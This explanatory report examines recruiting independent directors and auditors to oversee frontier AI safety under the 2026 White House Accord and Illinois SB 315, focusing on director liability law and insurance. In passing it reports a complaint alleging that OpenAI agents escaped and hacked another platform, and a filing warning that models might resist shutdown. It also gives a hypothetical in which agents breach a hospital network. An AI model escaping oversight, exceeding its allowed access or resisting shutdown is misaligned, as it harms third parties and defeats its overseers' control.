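# Recruiting independent directors and auditors to oversee AI safety

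## What directors and auditors of AI safety are being asked to do

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. So far these companies have done much of their safety testing themselves. In September 2026, all five and the chip maker Nvidia promised that an independent committee of each company's board and an outside auditor or evaluator would also check its safety controls. Illinois has passed a law requiring the largest developers to pay for an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

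Promises and laws of this kind create jobs that experienced directors and established audit firms may turn down, because they have plenty of other work available. Why they might hesitate depends largely on what the jobs involve.

### Boards, committees and outside checkers

A company's board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and has a legal duty to oversee the business. Shareholders normally elect its members. Most directors of a large company serve part-time, alongside other careers or other boards, and know the company mainly through what its managers send them. An independent director is not an employee and has no material tie to the company beyond the board seat.

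A full board meets only occasionally, so it hands particular subjects to committees of a few directors. Every company listed on a US stock exchange has an audit committee, which oversees financial reporting and hires the financial auditor. Its members must be independent, so that the managers who prepared the accounts do not also choose who examines them. The financial auditor, an accounting firm, tests the accounts against published accounting rules, follows published auditing standards, and signs an opinion in a standard form.

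A safety committee, whatever the company calls it, is a board committee that oversees the safety of AI models. It looks much like an audit committee on an organisation chart, but its members have far less to guide them. Audit committee members read a report about the past year, expressed in money and measured against rules written by outsiders. The members of a safety committee oversee models whose behaviour can change with each round of training and which may harm people who have never dealt with the company.

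Committees that oversee physical products are perhaps a closer comparison. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many of the major disputes about US company directors, refused to dismiss a shareholder suit over the Boeing board's oversight of airplane safety. The law firm Weil Gotshal concluded in *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) that boards and their committees need to monitor "mission critical" safety risks and keep records of the monitoring that they can later produce to shareholders. But AI companies' directors have less outside support than an aircraft maker's directors, who can look to a regulator that certifies each design. No US agency has to certify a frontier model before its release.

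External auditors and evaluators both work from outside the company, but they do different jobs. An external auditor is a firm that tests a company's claims or controls against stated criteria and signs a conclusion on whether the company met those criteria. Regulators, investors or customers may then rely on that conclusion. An evaluator is an organisation that tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, usually without giving a formal audit opinion. It might report, for example, that a model completed a simulated cyberattack in a certain share of trials, and leave others to decide whether that is acceptable.

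Some of these roles existed before the recent promises. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, now a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, has authority over the company's safety practices. When OpenAI made the committee more independent in 2024, PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator forms an “independent” safety board* said it was unclear how independent it could be, since its members also sat on the wider board. Under company law, a board committee consists of directors by definition, and it is independent if they do not work for the company or depend on it. But readers may well expect an "independent safety board" to be more separate from the main board. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and the company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, separate from its investors, that elects and removes a majority of its directors.

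### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed a one-page document, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of the chip maker AMD and the software company Palantir did not sign either.

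The text, much of which appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

- The company runs internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment being, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they must also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
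- An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that somebody fixes whatever goes wrong.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board oversees the teams that operate the controls, receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors and evaluators, and has "to ensure any issues identified are remediated".

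The outside firm examines the company's controls, but the company decides what those controls are meant to do. The directors' duty is larger, because they not only receive reports, as committees ordinarily do, but are also responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed. The engineers who will fix them answer to the chief executive.

Each company promises to "designate" a committee, which it could do by giving the job to a committee it already has, including its audit committee. This may reduce the number of new people needed. OpenAI and Anthropic have safety committees that might serve. Each company would still need a firm or organisation willing to do the outside assessment.

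The page lists no qualifications for the auditor, the evaluator or the directors, and it sets no test of independence. An accounting firm that also sells consulting to the company, or an evaluator that depends on the company for access to its models, might or might not count as independent. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method; the companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. The four commitments do not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

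Musk's description of the arrangement makes the question of independence harder. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026), he called it "grading each other's homework" and said this was better than companies assessing only their own work. Taken literally, the phrase means that rivals would examine one another, and it is hard to call a direct competitor an independent auditor in any usual sense. He may have been speaking loosely, but nothing in the pledge's text contradicts his description, and an audit firm considering the work would want to know whether the other five signatories share his view.

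No law enforces the commitments. Trump called them "morally binding" and said of the companies that "they're going to police themselves". The signatories accepted that it may one day make sense to turn the commitments into laws or regulations. On 4 October Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* describes it as coordinating government policy and engagement with industry under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The task force has taken up the Accord, but any pressure it puts on the companies is political.

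Two months later, on 3 December 2026, officials from the task force met the six companies (xAI now under the name SpaceX). The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives the schedule the White House announced. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord.

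This order of events is awkward for an auditor. A firm that accepts the engagement in December does so at least a month before the minimum standards for the controls are due, so it may have to agree to a scope and a fee before seeing what it will test. The work has also been described differently over time. In September, an outside auditor or evaluator was to assess whether controls worked, but the December statement refers to an auditor hired "to monitor model safety", which sounds like ongoing monitoring of the models themselves. The committee's task has also changed, from overseeing the controls and getting problems fixed to reviewing compliance with the Accord. These differences may be unintentional, since press statements are often loosely worded, but a lawyer advising a candidate would still ask about them.

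The report of the December meeting does not name any auditor that a signatory had hired or any committee that a signatory had designated. The committees at OpenAI and Anthropic existed before the Accord, so they are not in themselves evidence that either company has carried out this part of it.

### The Illinois audit law

Illinois Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, makes audits a legal duty, whereas the Accord contains only a promise. The bill requires annual audits of "large frontier developers", but not of every company that trains frontier models, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The laws of California and New York do not require audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that these laws have large developers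 describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, which leaves the use of outside assessors to each developer's stated policy.

Law firms' summaries of the act differ slightly on what the auditor must audit. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under the act and also evaluates the internal controls meant to keep it within the law. DLA Piper (2026) reads the audit as covering compliance with one section of the act, on frontier AI frameworks, which are the documents in which developers set out how they handle catastrophic risk. On that reading, the auditor could leave out the developer's other duties, such as reporting safety incidents to the state.

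Even the narrower audit would take a lot of work. According to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework covers risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the risks of models that the company uses only internally. The developer must implement the framework as well as write it, so an auditor cannot just read the document. On either reading, though, the auditor judges whether the company complied. A developer could comply fully and still release a model that does harm, and members of the public who see the word "audit" may take compliance to mean that the model is safe.

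The act is more detailed about the auditor than the Accord is. Skadden reports that the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier AI. Latham & Watkins mention experience employing or contracting specialists as part of that competence, so an accounting firm could perhaps qualify through the specialists it engages. The software vendor Carahsoft summarises the independence rule as a ban on the auditor having any financial interest in the developer. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do with their financial auditors.

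Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the lead auditor must sign the audit report, which must address substantial compliance or material deviations, the developer's internal controls and governance, the audit method and any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The developer keeps the full version for as long as the model is in use, plus five years, so there would be a detailed record of the audit if the auditor missed something.

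Civil penalties for breaking the act are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Carahsoft. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and private parties cannot sue under it. This does not settle whether people harmed by a model, or investors who relied on an audit report, could sue an auditor under other laws.

### Why a qualified person might decline

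Most of the competing explanations are inferred from law and incentives rather than from reasons candidates have given for turning down a board seat or an audit engagement.

Some candidates may decline to become directors because they fear that shareholders will sue them for failing to oversee a model that causes serious harm. Others think this fear is exaggerated, because company charters, promises to pay legal costs and insurance together mean that honest directors hardly ever pay from their own pockets. An audit firm faces a similar risk, since a single signed conclusion that proves wrong could cost it far more than its fee. People may also decline because nobody has defined the task well enough for them to know when they have done it properly. A director may think that they would be responsible for a model's safety without having the power to stop its release. The pay may also be too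 small for the work and the risk, or so large and so tied to the company's share price that anyone who accepted it would no longer look independent.

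## The view that personal liability keeps directors away

Directors are not normally personally liable for what their company does. Fontenot, Broder and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Governance 2026*, state that directors of AI developers may be liable if they take a direct part in wrongdoing or completely neglect to supervise. A careful candidate for a safety committee has reason to worry about the second exception, because the committee exists to supervise, an outside auditor will tell it in writing what has gone wrong, and the harm could be larger than any a board has had to explain in court.

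### The oversight duty

Delaware law governs the directors of companies incorporated there, such as Anthropic (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It requires them to inform themselves and decide with reasonable attention (the duty of care) and to act honestly for the company's benefit (the duty of loyalty). Most large companies' charters free directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a shareholder seeking damages from a director usually has to show disloyalty or bad faith.

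Directors can breach the oversight duty in two ways. They can fail to make any good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to the board, or they can have such a system and consciously fail to monitor it, for example by disregarding its warnings. In both cases, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

This requirement explains why a breach counts as bad faith. A director who misjudges a warning and lets the company carry on has made a mistake, perhaps a careless one. But a director who knows that the warning calls for a response and does nothing has stopped acting faithfully for the company, and the charter clause does not cover that. *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, an article by the law firm Akin, quotes the original test, which sets a high bar because only "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise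 oversight" shows the necessary lack of good faith.

### From Caremark to Boeing

The duty takes its name from Caremark International, a health care company that pleaded guilty to mail fraud after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for referrals. It paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements, and shareholders sued the directors for allowing the misconduct. But the company had an ethics guide and internal compliance audits, and its board had received reports on both. In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that an adequate reporting system exists, but that a claim that they failed in this duty was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

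Stone v. Ritter (2006) concerned AmSouth, a bank that paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees had not reported suspicious transactions. The board had approved a compliance programme with its own officer and department, and received regular reports. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the suit against the directors because the employees' failure did not show that the directors had acted in bad faith. The court also set out the two kinds of breach and placed them under the duty of loyalty.

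Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose contaminated ice cream caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results, but the minutes showed no sign that these had reached the board. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. It held that having managers who dealt with food safety and undergoing government inspections did not amount to oversight by the board.

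Boeing's directors faced both kinds of claim after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. In 2021, the Court of Chancery found that shareholders had adequately alleged that no board committee was directly responsible for airplane safety and that the board did not regularly discuss it. The court also found adequate their allegation that the directors treated the first crash, in October 2018, mainly as a public relations problem when it should have alerted them to a safety problem. The second crash came less than five months later. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which was paid to Boeing entirely by the directors' insurers and not by the directors themselves.

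Neither Marchand nor Boeing went to trial, so no court found that the directors had acted in bad faith. The rulings still matter to a candidate because a suit that survives a motion to dismiss is expensive and slow. Both courts also gave special weight to safety risks central to the business. An AI developer would find it hard to argue that model safety was a side issue. This would be especially hard for Anthropic, whose registration statement includes "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" in its public benefit purpose.

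### What an auditor's written finding changes

Plaintiffs often fail to prove the second kind of breach because they cannot show what the directors knew. The White House Accord would give plaintiffs some of that evidence, because a committee member who has received the auditor's report can no longer claim not to have been told.

Employees' complaints will also reach directors. Fontenot and colleagues explain that California requires large frontier developers to have an internal whistleblower process and to share the disclosures, and the company's responses, with officers and directors every quarter. A director could therefore receive the same warning from an engineer and from the auditor, which would make it harder to explain why the committee took no action.

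The Accord also makes directors unlikely to face the claim that Blue Bell's directors did, because a company with a safety committee, an auditor and regular reports plainly has a reporting system. They have more to fear from claims that they failed to act on warnings they received. How much they must do about a warning is less clear. In the Mondaq version of its article, Akin points out that directors overseeing AI have no baseline of required practice like the one that assures audit committees they have done enough.

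### A finding followed from report to lawsuit

Suppose an auditor examines how a developer monitors its AI agents during training. Monitoring failures are quite plausible. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which several non-profits filed together, alleges that OpenAI took days to discover that hundreds of its agents had escaped in July and hacked another company's platform.

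In February the auditor samples 200 training runs and finds that in 30 of them nobody reviewed the alerts from the monitoring software. It rates the finding as serious and sends its report to the three members of the safety committee. The minutes of the March meeting record that the committee received the report and that management would look into it, but they give no deadline and name nobody as responsible. In June the committee meets again and does not discuss the finding. In August AI agents from an unreviewed run break into a hospital's network and patients come to harm. The company faces claims and fines, and its share price falls.

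A shareholder can then ask to inspect the committee's minutes and the papers its members received, as Delaware law allows for a proper purpose. The shareholder's lawyers can use these to show a written warning, no recorded response, and harm of the kind the auditor had warned about. The shareholder would bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf. Any damages would go to the company, and the injured patients would have to bring their own claims.

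Because the claim belongs to the company, the shareholder must also explain why the board cannot fairly decide whether to pursue it. This usually means alleging specific facts showing that at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability, or depend on someone who does. Three committee members on a board of nine would not be enough. The shareholder's lawyers would look for signs that other directors had also seen the report or were too close to the chief executive to judge the matter.

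The directors would ask the court to dismiss the suit. At that stage the judge takes the specific facts in the complaint as true and draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour. The judge could reasonably infer from nearly empty minutes that the committee did nothing.

Suppose instead that the committee questions the auditor in March without managers in the room, gives the head of monitoring 30 days to fix the problem, and has the auditor test again in May. The auditor finds five unreviewed runs out of 200, and the committee accepts a plan to deal with them. The August break-in still happens and does just as much harm. This suit would probably fail, because the directors responded to the warning, and an honest response that falls short is not bad faith.

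### Scott Kupor's warning

In October 2026 Scott Kupor, a member of the administration's AI task force, claimed that directors who ignore auditors' findings may be personally liable. This is a fair statement of Delaware law if "ignore" means knowing about a finding and deliberately doing nothing. It does not mean that directors are liable whenever a finding turns out to have mattered or whenever they honestly disagreed with the auditor. No law enforces the Accord, so shareholders would have to sue under state company law, as they could before the Accord existed.

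Under this standard, directors can be quite inattentive without being held liable. Hackers inserted malicious code into SolarWinds software and used it to enter customers' systems, including those of US government agencies. Shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years before the attack became public. The Court of Chancery dismissed their suit in 2022 because it thought the board's oversight was poor but not in bad faith. The court also noted that the shareholders had not tied the board's failure to any law that SolarWinds had broken. Plaintiffs in successful oversight cases usually make that connection.

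Directors of AI developers may not be able to rely on that last point for long. Under the California law that Fontenot and colleagues describe, a large developer must publish how it manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also follow what it has published. If the company in the example had promised to review every alert, the unreviewed runs could break the law, and directors who knew about them would be in a weaker position than SolarWinds' directors were.

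Attorneys at the law firm Akerman note in Law360's *Operational AI Washing* that no final Delaware decision has yet applied Caremark to failures of AI governance. Kupor's warning is accurate about a narrow kind of misconduct, but without such decisions a candidate's lawyer could not say exactly where it begins.

### Misstatements in a share offering

Directors of a company that sells shares to the public can also be liable without having acted in bad faith. Before the sale, the company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that it needed to include, and they do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. They can sue the company, the banks that sold the shares, everyone who was a director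 at the time of filing, and anyone the statement named, with their consent, as about to join the board.

A director can avoid liability by proving that they made a reasonable investigation and that they believed, on reasonable grounds, that the statements were true when the registration took effect. The law measures reasonableness by the care that a prudent person would take in managing their own property. For passages that an expert has certified, such as audited accounts, it is enough that the director had no reasonable ground to doubt them. Most passages about model safety will have no such certification, so directors would have to investigate those themselves.

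Courts make little allowance for new directors. BarChris, a builder of bowling alleys, added a bank chairman to its board about a month before the registration statement for its offering took effect in 1961. He made general enquiries about the company and accepted its officers' assurances. A federal court in New York held in 1968 that this was not a reasonable investigation of the parts of the statement that no expert had certified. A safety specialist who joined a board shortly before a listing could be in much the same position, and might know far more about models than about securities filings.

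Listing matters because Section 11 covers registered offerings but not private ones. Investors who buy shares privately generally have to prove fraud to win damages under federal securities law. Two frontier developers went public in 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Anthropic's offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each.

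By a rough calculation, if investors learned that the filing had concealed a serious failure of monitoring, and the shares stood at $60 when they sued, the loss would be $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion on 980 million shares. The defendants could subtract any part of the fall that had other causes, and an outside director who did not know of the falsehood would owe only a portion matching their own responsibility. Even 0.1% of $22.5 billion, however, is $22.5 million. Former outside directors of the telecoms company WorldCom paid about $25 million of their own money in 2005 to settle claims over two bond offerings, though such large personal payments are rare.

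Anthropic has warned investors about many risks, which makes it harder for them to claim later that it misled them. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports warnings that models might resist being shut down, and that new ones might arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. But a warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court used this reasoning to revive a securities fraud suit against Google's parent, Alphabet, which had found a flaw that exposed users' data but had not updated the risks listed in its quarterly reports. Directors who approve an AI developer's filing therefore need to know which of the listed dangers have already occurred.

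Someone who joins Anthropic's board now is not liable under Section 11 for the 2026 offering, because they were not a director when the company filed for it. They would be exposed to liability for any registered offering made while they serve. Hindustan Times reports that on the day the shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required. If a later registration statement repeated that promise, every director would need reasonable grounds for believing it.

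### Time, testimony and reputation

A company or its insurers may pay for a director's lawyers and for a settlement, but the director still has to go through the case. Shareholders of Facebook, now Meta, began suing its directors in 2018 for failing to make the company honour an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission on users' privacy. The trial opened in July 2025, and the parties settled on its second day for $190 million, a figure they disclosed later. Jeffrey Zients, who sat on the board from 2018 to 2020, testified five years after leaving it.

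Court papers can also damage the reputation of a director who never pays anything. In the Boeing case, the company's lead director, David Calhoun, had made public statements about how quickly and thoroughly the board responded to the crashes. The judge, taking the shareholders' allegations as true, described those statements as false. Her opinion remains public, and because the case settled, no trial would test the allegations. For someone whose career depends on a reputation for good judgment, such as a retired regulator or a university scientist, this may be a stronger reason to decline a board seat than the risk of paying damages.

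The publicity would probably be worse after an AI disaster. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote company leaders at length about catastrophe, including a passage Anthropic had added to its filing two days earlier. A director who read such warnings and stayed on the board could expect lawyers to quote them again.

### Suits against AI developers' directors

No known suit has yet accused a frontier developer's independent directors of failing to oversee the safety of its models. The non-profits' complaint of 12 November 2026 is close in subject, since it seeks a court order to stop the development of frontier models. It names companies and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants, but no individual directors, and it does not seek damages.

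State governments have sued OpenAI as well. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida sued in June 2026 and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in November. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others.

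An earlier case did name a director, Sam Altman, who is also OpenAI's chief executive. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing Altman of rushing a model to release over the objections of safety staff. That claim concerns what he did as an executive, so it has little bearing on part-time directors who do not decide release dates.

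A new suit against Alphabet's board looks more like the oversight cases. *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that a shareholder alleges in a California federal court that the directors ignored signs that Google was misleading the public and unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints. The suit was newly filed in November 2026, so the allegations are untested, and they concern copyright and biometric data, not dangerous behaviour by models. This focus fits the Delaware cases, in which plaintiffs do best when they can point to a law the company has broken. From 2028, the published reports of the Illinois audits may make that easier to do in safety cases too.

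## The view that directors are well protected

Boeing's directors were typical in leaving their insurers to pay for the 737 MAX settlement. In *Outside Director Liability*, the law professors Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006) searched for exceptions and found very few. They concluded that shareholders often sue outside directors, meaning those with no management job at the company, but that these directors hardly ever spend their own money on damages or lawyers. They thought the risk was far lower than many board members believed. If they are right, a lawsuit could take up a safety committee member's time and damage their reputation, but it probably wouldn't touch their savings.

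Directors of Delaware companies have several layers of protection. Each has gaps, and another layer often covers them.

### Exculpation

Delaware's legislature acted after Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985) alarmed many boards. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union had agreed to sell the company without informing themselves properly. The parties settled for $23.5 million, but the directors had only $10 million of insurance. According to the public account, the buyer paid the rest and asked each director to give $135,000 to charity.

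In 1986 Delaware added Section 102(b)(7) to its corporation law. It lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for breach of duty. Under the text reproduced in Stradley Ronon's *Director and Officer Protections*, a charter cannot protect a director who was disloyal, acted in bad faith, knowingly broke the law or took an improper personal benefit.

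Black and colleagues point out that such a clause in effect requires a court to dismiss a suit for damages that alleges only carelessness. But it applies only to state-law claims by the company and its shareholders, so it is no defence to a Section 11 claim over a share offering.

### Indemnification

Section 145 of the same law lets a company pay a director's costs. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 145* explains that when outsiders sue a director, the company can pay judgments, fines and settlements as well as legal expenses. The law merely permits most of these payments, but almost all public companies have bylaws or contracts that oblige them to pay whatever the law allows. Companies can also pay lawyers' bills as they arrive, provided the director promises to repay the money if he or she turns out not to be entitled to it.

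To be indemnified, a director must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not against them. In the Walt Disney litigation, the Delaware Court of Chancery said in 2005 that a director who consciously disregards their responsibilities fails to act in good faith. A director who deliberately ignored an auditor's finding could therefore lose both exculpation and indemnification.

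Protection is also limited in suits that shareholders bring on the company's behalf. The company may pay the director's legal expenses but not a judgment or settlement, since it would then be refunding damages it had just received. This matters a great deal for a safety committee, because shareholders normally bring oversight claims this way.

Directors also cannot count on indemnification for damages under Section 11. The Securities and Exchange Commission considers such indemnification against public policy, although courts have rarely had to rule on this. Nearly all securities suits settle, and the settlements usually state that the defendants deny wrongdoing.

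### Insurance

Directors' and officers' insurance fills much of this gap. Side A pays directors when the company cannot, Side B refunds the company for what it pays on their behalf, and Side C covers claims against the company itself. Delaware law lets companies buy insurance for their directors "whether or not the corporation would have the power to indemnify" them (statute quoted in McDermott and Fehling, 2022, *Delaware Corporations May Use Captives to Insure Non-Indemnifiable Loss*). Boeing's insurers could therefore pay a settlement that Boeing could not have paid for its directors.

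Most policies exclude deliberate fraud, crime and illegal personal profit. But many apply the fraud exclusion only after a final court ruling of fraud, so a director who settles first keeps the cover. Black and colleagues note that these exclusions are considerably narrower than the good-faith condition on indemnification, since they require some dishonesty. A director who consciously neglected a safety warning, without lying or profiting, may therefore still have insurance after losing the other two protections.

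Insurance can fail for reasons unrelated to the director. If managers lied in the application, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy for everyone, unless its terms protect people who didn't know about the lie. The company's own claims can use up cover that it shares with its directors. Larger companies often buy separate Side A policies to deal with this, and some insurers sell cover that only outside directors can use.

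Since 2022 Delaware companies have also been able to insure their directors through a captive, an insurer that the company owns or controls. The Delaware General Assembly's *SB203* (2022) requires these policies to contain certain exclusions, but one insured person's misconduct does not trigger them for another. A wealthy developer could use a captive if ordinary insurers refused to cover AI, but the captive could pay claims only from the money the company had put into it and any cover it had bought from other insurers.

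### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. The directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law mostly prevents this duty from making them answerable in court to more people than ordinary directors are.

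Under that section, a director's balancing decision satisfies their duties to the company and its shareholders if it was informed and disinterested, and if at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A company's promise to benefit members of the public does not by itself give them a right to sue its directors. Since 2020, a failure to balance these interests has not counted as bad faith or disloyalty for exculpation and indemnification, unless the charter provides otherwise.

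If Anthropic's board delayed a profitable model because an evaluator had found a dangerous capability, a shareholder who thought the board gave too much weight to safety would have a very weak claim. So would a shareholder who thought an informed and disinterested board had released a model too early. Section 365 protects decisions about how to balance profit and safety, but it is much less help to a director who received the evaluator's report and never considered it, because the oversight duty still applies.

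### The record of payments

Black and colleagues looked for cases from 1980 through 2005 in which outside directors of public companies had paid damages, settlements or legal costs without being fully reimbursed. Court records often do not show who funded a settlement, so the researchers also searched news reports and case law and telephoned people likely to know. These were senior partners at 24 law firms that represented plaintiffs and 67 that mainly represented defendants or insurers, and executives at eight insurers and seven insurance brokers. Quite often, one person thought an outside director had paid, but others explained that an insurer or the company had.

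They found 13 cases. Ten concerned failures of oversight, two concerned disloyalty such as self-dealing, and one concerned a change to directors' share options that the board had no power to make. By comparison, investors filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone, though most securities suits do not name outside directors. Van Gorkom was the only one of the 13 in which directors paid after a trial.

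WorldCom's outside directors made the largest payment. Ten Enron directors paid $13 million to settle with investors, and Enron's outside directors paid another $1.5 million in a case about the company's pension plan. Most of the other cases involved small companies and received little publicity. Ramtek, a computer graphics company, had no directors' insurance, and two members of its audit committee paid a total of $300,000 plus their legal fees. Baldwin-United sold directors' insurance to other companies but had not bought any for itself, so its directors had to pay their own lawyers.

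Apart from Van Gorkom, all the oversight cases involved insolvent companies. Black and colleagues describe a "perfect storm" in which a director with good insurance could still have to pay. In this scenario, the company is insolvent and the likely damages exceed what it and its insurers can pay. There is also a large Section 11 claim or an unusually strong securities fraud claim, and the people most at fault are wealthy enough to be worth pursuing. Directors can also lose money when an insolvent company has little or no insurance, because defending even a weak case may cost them more than settling it.

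This is good evidence that payments were rare, though the researchers said they may have missed some early cases. It is less certain that the pattern still holds, because the study ended well before the Marchand and Boeing rulings and nobody appears to have repeated the count. The Boeing settlement nevertheless fits the pattern, because the company was solvent and its insurers paid.

The largest later exception concerned directors' own pay, not their oversight. In 2023 Tesla's directors agreed to return about $735 million in cash and stock awards to settle a claim that they had overpaid themselves. A safety committee member can avoid most of that risk by accepting modest pay that shareholders have approved.

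### A worked claim

The figures in this example are invented. A developer has nine directors, six of them outside directors, and $300 million of directors' insurance. The company shares $200 million of that cover with the directors, and the other $100 million is Side A cover that only individuals can use. One of the company's AI agents causes serious harm, the share price falls, and claimants seek $500 million from the directors. Defending the case costs $20 million.

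Suppose the company is solvent and investors sue both it and its directors for misleading them. Even if the company settles for the full $500 million and pays all the lawyers, the directors pay nothing. The company can recover $200 million from the shared insurance, which leaves it paying $320 million, including legal fees. The investors have little reason to pursue the directors' homes and savings when the company can pay the whole sum.

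In a suit on the company's behalf, exculpation should end the case if the directors were merely careless. If the court lets a claim of bad faith proceed, the company can pay the $20 million in legal costs while the directors' good faith is undecided, but it cannot pay their settlement. The insurers can contribute up to $300 million, assuming the company does not claim its legal costs from them.

The shareholder's lawyers then have to choose between an insured settlement and a trial. Suppose the nine directors could add $90 million of their own assets to the $300 million of insurance. A win at trial would then produce at most $390 million, however much the judge awarded. If the lawyers think they have a 60% chance of winning, a trial is worth $234 million on average, and they should prefer an insured settlement of $260 million. They would have a credible reason to demand the directors' own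 money only if they put their chance of winning above about 77%, because only then is a trial worth more than the full insurance. Even then, a finding of deliberate fraud might release the insurers and leave only the $90 million to collect.

A settlement within the insurance is therefore likely, but the directors are not completely safe. If the case went to judgment for $500 million, the insurance would not cover $200 million of it, and the directors could lose everything they owned.

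Now suppose that the accident bankrupts the company, leaving it no money to indemnify anyone. The company has already spent $180 million of the shared insurance on other suits, and lawyers take $20 million of the remaining $120 million. Investors who bought shares in a recent offering sue under Section 11, which does not require them to prove bad faith.

If a court found each of the six outside directors 5% responsible, each would owe $25 million. Under the federal rule that Black and colleagues describe, that amount could rise by half if other defendants could not pay their shares. Together the six would owe between $150 million and $225 million. Insurance would cover at most $100 million of this, leaving a shortfall of roughly $8 million to $21 million for each director.

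The type of insurance makes a large difference. If the whole $300 million had been Side A cover for individuals, $280 million would have remained after legal costs, enough to cover even the larger sum as long as the executives had not used too much of it for themselves.

### Losses larger than any policy

AI developers may be more likely than most companies to suffer the kind of loss that puts directors' own money at risk. Anthropic warned in its registration statement that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). It also warned that it might not find cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

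These warnings are about the company's insurance, which also matters to directors because a developer that has to pay a huge claim from its own funds is more likely to become insolvent, and then it cannot indemnify them.

OpenAI's cover also looks small compared with the possible claims. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), summarising a Financial Times report, put OpenAI's insurance for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million, though sources disputed the figure. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims that insurers would not fully cover.

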